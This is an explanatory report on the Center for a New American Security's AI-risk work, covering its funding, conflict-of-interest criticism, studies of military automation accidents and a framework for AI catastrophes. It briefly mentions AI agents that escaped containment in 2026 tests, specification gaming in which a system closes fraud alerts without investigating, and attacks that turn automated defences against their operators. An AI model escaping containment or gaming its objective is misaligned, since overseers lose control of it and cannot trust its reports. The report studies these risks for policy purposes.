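# The Center for a New American Security on frontier AI accidents, catastrophe and stability

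## What is CNAS, and how did it come to work on AI risk?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies US defence and foreign policy. For most of the past decade it has also published work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), first in weapons and military command, and later in the large commercial models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build. CNAS writes mainly for US officials, so its reports tend to end with recommendations for the Pentagon, the Commerce Department or Congress.

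Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, who had both served in the Pentagon under President Clinton, founded CNAS in January 2007 and ran it until 2009, according to CNAS (2013). It has 45 to 50 full-time employees and seven research programmes, and its budget for the 2023 fiscal year was $13.6 million, according to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Flournoy now chairs the board, and Richard Fontaine, once a foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, is chief executive. CNAS calls itself bipartisan, but the conservative Capital Research Center, in InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, describes CNAS's leaders as former Democratic officials and politicians.

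CNAS has no formal power and says it does not lobby. It reaches officials by publishing reports, briefing government staff in private and responding to government requests for comment. In May 2023, for example, the White House science office invited comments on national AI priorities, and CNAS experts sent a response about the most capable models. CNAS also brings more than 800 people to a conference each June and runs a year-long fellowship for 20 to 25 rising national security professionals. Former staff take government jobs, and current staff may advise presidential campaigns in their own time. This access depends on who is in office. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would curb ties with several think tanks, including CNAS, and bar service members from certain fellowships at them.

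CNAS takes no institutional positions, so it has no official policy on AI. Each publication reflects only its authors' views, and they are free to disagree with one another. But management decides whom to hire and which projects to raise money for, and those choices have given the AI work a recognisable direction.

### From a task force to the AI Policy Lab

In 2018 CNAS set up a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security as part of a multi-year effort, as the trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Washington Finally Takes AI Seriously*. Its members included former senior officials, company executives and academics. Robert Work, a former CNAS chief executive and deputy secretary of defence, was a co-chair. In August 2021 CNAS (2021) named Sarah Sewall of IQT, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, to lead it with him. The task force's brief was to consider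 how the United States should respond to the security challenges of AI, and accidents were only one of these.

Other early projects dealt more directly with accidents and misjudgement between states. In September 2018, Carnegie Corporation made a two-year grant, described in its *Center for a New American Security*, for work on AI and international stability, including draft agreements that CNAS was to develop through dialogues with foreign experts. In the same month, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy paid for Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, to take his warnings about technological risk to a wider audience. These projects were small compared with the grant of several million dollars that Open Philanthropy recommended in July 2022. By the following summer, CNAS had a team called "AI Safety and Stability". The team's reading list in CNAS's *Sharper* (2023) covered subjects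 from chip smuggling and the regulation of new models to nuclear weapons.

By December 2025 CNAS had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the project's name, making it "AI Security and Stability". Governments made similar changes that year. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the US Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute in June. The project's aims suggest that CNAS was still interested in safety. *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* still includes "risks of future misalignment or loss of control from agentic AI systems" in the first line of effort. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues objectives other than those its developers or users intended, and an agentic system is one that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. In April 2026 CNAS still stressed proper alignment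 in a press release about new advisers (CNAS 2026).

CNAS's technology programme now places the project under the heading *America's AI Leadership*, which is about securing and extending a US lead, with governance as one of several means. The new name therefore fits the change in how CNAS presents the work to Washington. It is weak evidence about what the authors believe, and CNAS has not published a reason for the new name.

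Hiring continued under the new name. In December 2025 CNAS (2025) announced three recruits: Daniel Remler, who had led AI policy in the office of the State Department's technology envoy; James Sanders, who had studied trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI; and Liam Epstein, who had run courses on AI safety and biosecurity. On 10 November 2026, CNAS launched the AI Policy Lab, which it called "a major expansion of its decade-plus leadership" in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The Lab joins the technology, defence, regional and economic programmes and holds workshops for companies, researchers and officials. CNAS's *AI Policy Lab* lists 26 people, half of them adjuncts (outside experts who hold a CNAS title alongside other work). In its statement of purpose, the Lab promises to "manage the risks" without naming misalignment, but one of the first reports on the same page, *Sovereign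 Agents*, opens with AI agents that escaped containment during tests in the summer of 2026.

### Frontier models, training compute and strategic stability

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise intelligence and answer questions about biology, so its developer cannot list every use in advance. Models also drop out of the frontier category as better ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but is no longer one. A rule for frontier models therefore needs a test of which models count, and the most popular proposal has been the amount of computation used to train them.

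That amount is training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). During training, a computer predicts the next piece of text, compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For the common designs each parameter takes part in about six operations per token (a word or part of a word), which gives a rule of thumb:

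training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need ten years for this at full speed, while ten thousand such chips would need about nine hours. People who want to govern AI care about hardware because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are physical goods that a government can count and whose sale it can restrict. The FLOP figure is a rough measure of danger, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same calculations and the figure leaves out the computing a model uses after training, when it works on a task.

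Strategic stability, a term from nuclear strategy, is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or escalate, even in a crisis. Suppose a government expects to lose A if it strikes first and a larger amount, B, if its rival does. If it puts the chance of an imminent attack at *p*, its average loss from waiting is *p* × B, so striking looks better once *p* is greater than A/B. When both sides have submarines that would survive an attack and retaliate, striking first is nearly as ruinous as being struck. With A at 90 and B at 100, the government would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack before it gained anything by striking first. If a new technology let it destroy most of the rival's forces, A might fall to 30, and it would need to be only more than 30 per cent sure. AI could raise *p* by producing a false warning, or lower A by making submarines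 easier to track. Governments do not decide by formula, but CNAS authors worry about both pressures when they write about AI and the United States' nuclear rivals.

### The authors

Paul Scharre, the executive vice president, is the most prominent of them. He worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense before joining CNAS, and he wrote *Army of None* (2018), on autonomous weapons, and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), on AI and national power. Danzig, who was Navy secretary from 1998 to 2001, became chairman of CNAS in 2009. In his 2018 report, he warned that militaries would lose control of their own technology. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked with Scharre on measures to stop military AI from causing a war that nobody wanted.

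Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the Indo-Pacific programme and a former member of Vice President Biden's national security staff, writes on China. Bill Drexel, who also came to AI through the study of China, wrote a 2024 report on AI catastrophes with Caleb Withers, a researcher who has since worked on cyberattacks. Tim Fist, an engineer by background, and Janet Egan, a former Australian government official, have concentrated on chips and data centres; both are now adjuncts. Josh Wallin of the defence programme studies how the military tests AI. As a group they know government better than they know AI laboratories, and their technical claims often rest on other people's experiments.

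### Who pays

The largest identifiable funder of CNAS's AI work is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Many of the grants it recommends come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* records the 2018 award for Danzig, and larger awards followed.

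| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | $400,352 | Danzig's outreach on technological risk | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2020 | $24,350 | Planning for possible AI governance projects | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2020 | $116,744 | AI and security projects | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2021 | $101,187 over 18 months | Working group of US, Russian, Chinese and European experts on military AI | Open Philanthropy |
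| July 2022 | $5,149,398 over three years | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |
| 2025 | $8,324,325 over three years | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |

These six grants total about $14.1 million. The last provides about $2.8 million a year, a fifth of CNAS's total spending in 2024 ($13.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch). The funder lists the grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so it is paying for attention to a danger it already believes in. The resulting reports could still be right, but the number of them is poor evidence of how worried national security experts are in general.

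Companies and governments fund CNAS more broadly. According to a donor list reproduced by InfluenceWatch, the weapons maker Northrop Grumman and the US State Department each gave at least $500,000 in the 2020 fiscal year. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Lockheed Martin each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and Amazon's cloud business, Palantir and the Semiconductor Industry Association each gave between $50,000 and $99,999. InfluenceWatch reports that from 2019 to 2023 CNAS received $6.7 million from Pentagon contractors, $4.0 million from the US government and $2.8 million from foreign governments. In 2026 the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* placed CNAS among the three think tanks that had received the most money from contractors. The Quincy Institute is a think tank that argues for less use of American military force.

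Some of this money buys contact with researchers. Under its corporate programme, CNAS offers two private briefings a year for $35,000, four for $65,000 and six for $125,000 or more. Companies at the two higher levels may also attend selected private roundtables on research projects, and those at the highest level may nominate an executive for the advisory board, which has no governance role.

### The conflict-of-interest dispute

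The sharpest criticism of CNAS came just as many of its former staff were joining the Biden administration. The watchdog group Revolving Door Project examined CNAS publications for recommendations that would enrich donors, and summarized its findings in *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021). In 2018, a CNAS report suggested that the Air Force buy another 50 to 75 B-21 bombers, worth $33 billion to $49 billion to Northrop Grumman, without mentioning that the company was a major donor. In an earlier case, the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the rules on drone exports. After the Emirati embassy approved, CNAS published some of the findings with a call to loosen those rules and no mention of the payment.

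Responsible Statecraft (2020), the Quincy Institute's magazine, had already described a similar omission. A report on military purchasing recommended investment in private venture capital and named the venture arms of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Boeing had given CNAS nearly $1 million, and Lockheed Martin had given it $450,000. *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021), published in the same magazine, restated the case and was by someone who co-wrote the Revolving Door Project's study. So the critics are few and closely connected, but their examples are specific enough to check.

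In response, CNAS points to its rules. It requires each donor to accept in writing that CNAS keeps full control over content, publishes a yearly list of donors, and generally refuses anonymous gifts, with exceptions for some individuals. These rules answer only part of the complaint. Readers can find Northrop Grumman on the donor list, but the bomber report did not prompt them to look. According to the Revolving Door Project, CNAS's leaders accept that a conflict arises when an author discusses a donor's specific product. By that standard, the bomber report needed a disclosure. Neither this case nor the venture capital case shows that a donor changed an author's conclusion. The Emirati case comes closer, because the client had a say before publication.

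The critics of 2020 and 2021 focused on arms makers and foreign governments. CNAS's ties to AI companies have grown since. CNAS (2022) appointed Michael Sellitto as an adjunct senior fellow. He is head of global affairs at Anthropic, and that job is listed in both CNAS's *Michael Sellitto* and the Lab's staff list. In June 2025 Anthropic announced that Fontaine had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board. Trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious motive for bias, but Fontaine now has a duty to the company's mission while he runs an institution whose authors propose rules for the company.

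The overlap is already relevant to a current dispute. In March 2026, after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, Scharre told a CNAS panel that the label was contradictory because the military had used the company's tools in operations against Iran, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump's 'Messy Public Breakup'* (2026). The merit of that argument depends on its logic, not on who makes it. CNAS authors also do not reliably favour the industries that fund the center. In 2023, Fist and two co-authors called for inspections of exported chips and more money for the officials who enforce chip controls, which a semiconductor trade association would be unlikely to want. Anthropic, however, supports strict chip controls, so the CNAS authors' advice on that subject matches the company's interest.

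## Why did CNAS authors expect militaries to lose control of their own technology?

In reports for CNAS, Paul Scharre (February 2016) and Richard Danzig (May 2018) argued that armed forces risked building technologies they could not control, meaning technologies with effects their owners could not foresee or could not stop in time. They expected mostly ordinary causes, such as a software bug, a confused operator, false data from an enemy, or two systems that nobody had tried together. Neither was mainly worried about robots rebelling, and CNAS did not take up the subject of AI models that act against their operators until later.

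In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) examined what would happen when autonomous weapons failed. These weapons, few of which existed at the time, would select and attack targets by themselves once a human had switched them on. Scharre granted that they would work properly under most conditions, and he did not address whether they would be lawful or moral.

### Normal accidents and tight coupling

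Scharre took his theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called some disasters in complex, tightly coupled systems "normal accidents". In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads too fast for people to step in. Perrow argued that in systems with both traits, small faults will eventually combine into a serious accident, even if the staff are competent and each fault was preventable.

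The textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Then a pressure-release valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

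More testing reduces software errors but doesn't eliminate them. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates its software would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Testers also miss situations that look obvious afterwards. When eight F-22 fighters first flew across the Pacific, all their computers shut down at the International Date Line.

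### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Scharre's main military example is the Patriot, a US Army air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 24 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed its crew. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. An electronic identification system should have marked the jet as friendly but performed badly, as it had in many training exercises. The operator then accepted the computer's classification and approved the shot. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) instead describes the last step as a failure to override the machine in time, but in both accounts a human was present and did not prevent the deaths.

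After that accident the Army kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April one battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to ready, either not knowing or forgetting that it was in auto-fire mode and would shoot at once. The battery fired a missile that hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. Thirteen years later investigators still could not explain why the missile had homed in on that jet.

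The Patriots fired in only 11 engagements during the invasion, and 18 per cent of those engagements hit friendly aircraft. But the accident rate per possible encounter was tiny. Sixty batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory board put the possible encounters between them in the millions. The expected number of accidents is the chance of an accident per encounter multiplied by the number of encounters. A weapon that spares friendly aircraft in 99.99 per cent of encounters would still shoot down about 100 of them over a million encounters.

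### One flaw, many weapons

Identical weapons can all make the same mistake at once because they run the same software. A soldier may also fire at the wrong target, but human errors vary, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

Suppose each of a thousand gunners independently has a one in a thousand chance of a bad shot on any given day. Their army should expect about one bad shot a day, and the chance that all thousand err on the same day is practically zero. Now replace the gunners with a thousand identical weapons that share a flaw, and suppose that some condition triggers it on one day in a thousand. The average is still one bad shot a day, but all thousand happen on the same day, which could lose the army a battle or start a war.

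A flaw can also do more harm the farther a weapon can roam before anyone corrects it. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a human has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had a flaw that made them mistake some civilian object for an enemy radar, the Harpy would be much more likely to find such an object. A reusable drone with several missiles would be even worse, because it could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

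Militaries have enemies who hide how their own systems behave and try to trick the other side's, a danger that nuclear plants and airliners do not normally face. Scharre found a precedent in the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10 per cent in minutes. According to US regulators, an automated program made sales in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted by driving prices down further. Outside researchers disputed this account, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Several causes probably combined. Regulators have since added circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Nobody can halt a war in this way, so Scharre feared a "flash war" in which automated forces escalate before their commanders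 understand what is happening.

### Danzig's argument in *Technology Roulette*

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Danzig widens the subject from weapons to AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems in general. Open Philanthropy funded the work with a grant in August 2017. Danzig accepts the Pentagon's goal of technological superiority over all rivals but denies that superiority amounts to security. Superior weapons deter attacks, because an enemy who expects to lose will hold back, but they cannot deter accidents, because nobody chooses to have one.

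Danzig then describes the new technologies as complex, opaque, novel and interactive. Even experts cannot fully see how they work, there is little experience to learn from, and their behaviour depends on what other systems do. He expects them to produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which are outcomes that no one designed and that arise when systems combine. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of systems. In an illustration that is not Danzig's, twenty systems that can affect one another make 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, and forty make 780, any of which may be untested. Some of the systems will belong to the enemy, so neither side can test how its own systems interact with the other's before a war.

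Rivals also copy new technology quickly, and many will spend less on safety than the United States does. Their mistakes can harm people in other countries, as when a pathogen or computer virus escapes. Danzig concludes that pursuing superiority, even successfully, will probably increase the risk of losing control.

His evidence comes from nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems. Breaking Defense, drawing on his work and other sources, lists the Castle Bravo nuclear test, which was more powerful than its designers had predicted and exposed over 600 people to radiation. It also lists the two bombs that fell on North Carolina by accident in 1961, when only one switch in its safe position prevented a major catastrophe, according to a later official evaluation quoted by the National Security Archive. The US military has long counted no more than 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons.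 In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, a journalist, says that list is inaccurate and incomplete. This history supports both sides, because accidents were more common than the public knew but none caused a nuclear explosion.

The main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled an aircraft that had been flying normally. Scharre also uses this case and blames the crash partly on automation whose workings the crew could not see.

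Governments and companies came to depend on computer networks before securing them, and fixing them afterwards has been very expensive. Danzig had already described this dependence in a CNAS report, *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*. At its launch, according to Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, he said that technologists did not know how people would use their inventions, and that policymakers did not grasp how much those inventions had changed.

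### Is a human in the loop enough?

A weapon has a human "in the loop" if it must wait for a person's approval before each attack. Danzig wrote that this safeguard appears "to be of little and declining benefit". One reason, Breaking Defense explains, is that commanders now see the battlefield through screens. If a computer collects and interprets all the data, the person who approves its recommendation is not an independent check. If an AI system blamed Russia for a North Korean cyberattack, a human would still decide whether to retaliate, but against the wrong country. Operators may also lack the time to check or the training to understand what they are looking at.

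Danzig's historical example is the outbreak of war in 1914. The Kaiser had the final say, but when he asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him that the mobilisation plan was too intricate to change, which left him no usable choice.

Scharre put more faith in people than Danzig did. He agreed that they fail to prevent many accidents, but he valued their ability to stop the next one. Patriot crews could halt their batteries after a mistake, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft. In the terms of normal accident theory, a person who approves each shot loosens the coupling between one failure and the next. The two disagree less than it seems, because Scharre's safeguard works only when operators have time, training and a way to see that a shot went wrong. He admitted that they often lack the time when defending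 against mass missile attacks, and Danzig expected operators to have all three less often in the future.

Newer AI makes his prediction look more plausible. Scharre had noted that neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, sometimes identified meaningless patterns as animals with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Operators cannot easily anticipate mistakes that no human would make. Similarly, Maoz (2026), in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War*, calls the safeguard of keeping humans in the loop an illusion because people do not really understand how AI works inside.

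### What Danzig recommended

Danzig wants the Pentagon to assume that accidents will happen and to plan for them with some of the energy it now devotes to preparing for hostile acts. He also asks the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to design systems that limit the damage when they fail and recover easily, and to do this before anyone depends on them. They could build in off switches, like the one that shut down Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, after a set time. They could also bring in red teams, groups of outsiders who look for weaknesses in a plan.

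His report reprints a checklist from Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Before starting a programme, its managers were to consider:

- how long a major rival, or a terrorist group, would need to turn the technology into a weapon;
- whether the United States would regret having developed it if it leaked;
- how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the programme;
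- whether defences could come before the offensive capability or alongside it;
- whether a different design would make it harder to steal, copy or mass-produce;
- which red team could help to answer these questions.

The most demanding recommendation is to work with opponents. Danzig proposes agreed systems for reporting accidents, shared controls, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties. He points to the Cold War, when enemies set up hotlines and inspections, and notes that nine countries have nuclear weapons today instead of the dozens that many experts expected in the 1960s. But he also told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons were easier to control than AI because they cannot copy themselves or change their own code. By his account, then, the precedent shows that enemies can cooperate on safety, but not that they could verify an agreement about software.

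### Are such accidents really inevitable?

Some organisations run dangerous machines with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials and construction. In the next 40 years the Navy lost one submarine, the *Scorpion*, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

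Scharre discusses this record and answers that it belongs to one small community in one navy. Russian submarines have had far more accidents, and he thought it would be effectively impossible to hold every user of autonomous weapons to the Navy's standard. That is a good reply about how far the Navy's success could spread, but it does not justify the word "inevitable". Anything that can fail will fail if people use it for long enough, but a military needs to know whether to expect an accident every three years or every forty, and it cannot learn that from normal accident theory.

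A different objection is that many accidents have simpler causes. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 people in 1991. The battery's computer had lost precision because it had run for too long without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had already written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that soldiers would leave the computer on for so long. Ding does not consider this a normal accident. He blames a procurement process in which developers hear from soldiers too late to change the design.

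Ding also studies the 2003 shootdowns. The Tornado accident fits his explanation well, because the Army had already seen the identification system fail in exercises. The loss of the F/A-18C, which involved a phantom missile and a misunderstood mode, seems to fit Perrow's theory better. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, is closer to Ding. She traces major losses to management as much as to technology and argues that engineers could remove unnecessary complexity. If Ding and Leveson are right, militaries can prevent more accidents than Danzig implies, but only by changing how they buy and manage technology.

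Three months after Danzig's report, CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, published *AI and Autonomy in War*, which was more reassuring. It found that the commonly feared dangers of military AI posed little real risk of civilian casualties or friendly fire, partly because armed forces use weapons within a larger process of human decisions. The Patriots were also used within such a process, which did not prevent the three airmen's deaths but helped to prevent more.

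### The cost of falling behind

Avoiding autonomous weapons is also dangerous. More than 30 countries already had defensive weapons with modes that let them fire without waiting for human approval, because a large missile attack could overwhelm human operators. A navy that gave up these weapons would lose ships. Scharre therefore tells militaries to weigh the risk of using an autonomous weapon against the risk of not using it, and Danzig never asks the United States to abandon technological superiority.

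Danzig also says nobody can reliably estimate the risks of losing control. He has kept to this view, comparing AI in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* to the rise of the market economy, whose effects nobody in 1500 could have predicted. Without an estimate, he cannot show that the risk of losing control outweighs the risk of falling behind. His argument justifies off switches, red teams and accident planning, which are worth having even if the danger is modest, but it is a much weaker reason to delay a weapon that a rival is about to field.

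Some evidence suggests that official estimates err towards optimism. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* traces overconfidence in US military purchasing to wishful thinking, a "can-do" culture and programme managers who oversell their projects to win money. NASA managers were similarly overconfident about the space shuttle. Before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, they put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. A second shuttle, *Columbia*, broke up fewer than 100 missions after *Challenger*.

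## How could an AI failure become a national catastrophe?

Most of the accidents Scharre and Danzig studied killed between a few and a few hundred people. An AI failure would have to spread much further to become a national catastrophe. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, tries to explain how that could happen. At the time, officials were hearing about AI mainly from people worried about present harms, such as biased decisions, and people worried about human extinction. Drexel and Withers thought both groups were missing dangers of intermediate size. Their examples include biological weapons made with AI's help, a financial meltdown caused by AI trading, and an accidental exchange of weapons between automated command systems. AI could also weaken a state's response to a crisis by degrading the information the public relies on.

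### From emergency to extinction

Drexel and Withers rank crises by how well a state can respond to them, so their scale sets no numerical thresholds for deaths. An emergency needs a local response and a disaster needs a regional one. A catastrophe needs a response from the highest levels of the state, which at first cannot manage it or manage it badly. It kills many people or does great economic damage. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

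Disaster researchers have made similar distinctions for decades. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli argued in 2000 that emergencies, disasters and catastrophes are different phenomena, according to an essay from the Social Science Research Council. A speaker on a Columbia Public Health podcast called Hurricane Sandy a disaster but Hurricane Katrina a catastrophe, because Katrina overwhelmed the systems meant to handle it.

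On such a scale, a country's preparations help determine the size of the crisis. A week-long blackout might be a disaster in a country with spare generators and practised repair crews, but a catastrophe in one without them. But officials may not know where a crisis falls on the scale until they have started to respond, and perhaps not even then. The Social Science Research Council essay treats Covid-19 as clearly worse than a disaster, yet still raises the question of whether it was a catastrophe. By Drexel and Withers's definition it probably was, since the US government could not contain it and the estimated global death toll was nearly 29 million.

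Drexel and Withers want companies, officials and journalists to stop using "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, because experts disagree sharply about the risk of extinction and their dispute distracts from more immediate dangers. They consider catastrophes less speculative than extinction, since AI is closer to having the abilities that could help cause one. Many of these catastrophes would also be versions of dangers the government already prioritizes, such as biological attack and nuclear escalation.

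Official language does not follow this distinction between catastrophic and existential risk. In 2022 Congress ordered an assessment of "global catastrophic risk". RAND (2024), a research organisation, carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security and covered AI as one of six threats and hazards, along with asteroids. RAND describes global catastrophic risks as a matter of humanity's long-term survival, which Drexel and Withers would call existential.

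### The four dimensions

Drexel and Withers doubt that anyone can list the most likely AI catastrophes in advance, because so much depends on where people use AI. Instead, they sort 22 issues from earlier research into four "dimensions" of AI safety.

| Dimension | Question | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | What dangers come from the new things AI can do? | Dangerous, emergent and latent capabilities |
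| Technical safety challenges | How can technical failures make risks worse? | Alignment and specification gaming; loss of control; robustness; calibration; adversarial attacks; explainability and interpretability |
| Integration into complex systems | How can AI disrupt the high-risk systems that people add it to? | Automation bias; operator trust; the lumberjack effect; eroded sensitivity to operations; deskilling; tight coupling; emergent behaviour; release and proliferation |
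| Conditions of development | How do the circumstances of development affect safety? | Competitive pressure; deficient safety cultures; underinvestment in safety research; social resilience; engineering memory |

**New capabilities.** A model may have abilities that are plainly dangerous, such as finding flaws in a power company's software, or abilities that surprise its developers. An emergent capability is one that appears without specific training. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a CNAS report on cyberattacks, gives an example that comes close. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to operate a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and the model then managed unfamiliar software as well. A latent capability is already present but becomes visible only when people use the model differently. Google researchers improved language models' performance on a test of finding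 software flaws by a factor of 20, mainly by adding standard coding tools and letting the models explore and correct themselves. A safety test without those tools would have missed most of that ability.

**Technical failures.** A bank might reward an AI system for closing fraud alerts, and the system might learn to close them without investigating. This is specification gaming, a form of misalignment in which a system meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose. A system that lacks robustness may fail in conditions unlike those of its training. A well-calibrated system is right about 90 per cent of the time when it gives answers with 90 per cent confidence. If a system is poorly calibrated, supervisors cannot use its confidence to decide which answers to check. In an adversarial attack, someone designs an input to fool the system. Withers warns that hackers could trick an automated defence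 into shutting out the network's own staff. Interpretability researchers try to explain why a model gave a particular answer, which would help people catch all of these faults.

**Integration.** Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output, as when the Patriot operator accepted the computer's mistake about the Tornado. Operators who rarely intervene also lose their skills and their sense of what the system is doing. As a result, the more a system automates, the worse people perform when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The main example in Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. Having an operator confirm its actions was supposed to guarantee safety, but patients still suffered severe radiation burns. *Machine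 Failing* describes the USS *John S. McCain*'s 2017 collision with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. A Navy review criticised designers for adding automation without considering crews trained on older equipment.

The same dimension includes the spread of models between users. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's parameters, or weights, other people can keep their copies.

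Competition shortens testing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had only six days to evaluate OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. In that time it substantially raised the model's performance and concluded that there was still much room for improvement. Withers notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both acknowledge in their safety frameworks that they might drop precautions they would otherwise think justified if competitors do not take them. A slower danger is that engineers who remember an old failure eventually retire, while the machines may still be in use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in *AI Accidents* that the models of 2020 could still be running in critical systems decades later.

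### How a power grid could fail

Problems from all four dimensions could combine, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose several regional power companies buy the same AI system to forecast demand, move electricity between lines and disconnect computers that seem to have been hacked. The developer was racing a competitor and gave outside testers only a few days. The testers never connected the system to the software that controls the switches, so nobody found out how much of the grid it could rearrange by itself.

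Then a heatwave hits that is hotter than any in the training data. The system underestimates demand but reports high confidence, and the operators, who have trusted it for years, accept the forecast. Meanwhile, hackers use a newer AI model to find a flaw in the grid's sensors and feed the system false readings. The system mistakes the operators' computers for the source of the attack and locks the operators out. The engineers who once balanced the grid by hand have retired. When an overloaded line shuts down, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which shut down too. Other regions run the same system, which makes the same mistake there on the same afternoon.

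At first the blackout is an emergency for one power company. It becomes a disaster when several regions need repair crews, and a catastrophe if the federal government has no more crews to send while water pumps stop and hospital generators run out of fuel. A hot-weather test, a manual override or a different system in the next region might have kept the blackout small.

Drexel and Withers expect catastrophes to come from combinations of this kind, and some arithmetic supports them. Suppose four independent safeguards each fail one time in ten when something goes wrong, so that all four fail together once in 10,000 times. If rushed development triples each failure rate to three in ten, the chance that all four fail rises to 0.3⁴, or 81 in 10,000, which makes the catastrophe 81 times more likely. Losing independence matters even more, because four safeguards that rely on the same faulty model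 may fail together one time in ten.

Parts of this scenario have already happened without AI. Cyberattacks in 2015 and 2016, which Withers attributes to Russia, cut power to hundreds of thousands of Ukrainians. In July 2024 a flawed software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Neither event came close to a lasting national blackout.

### Biological weapons

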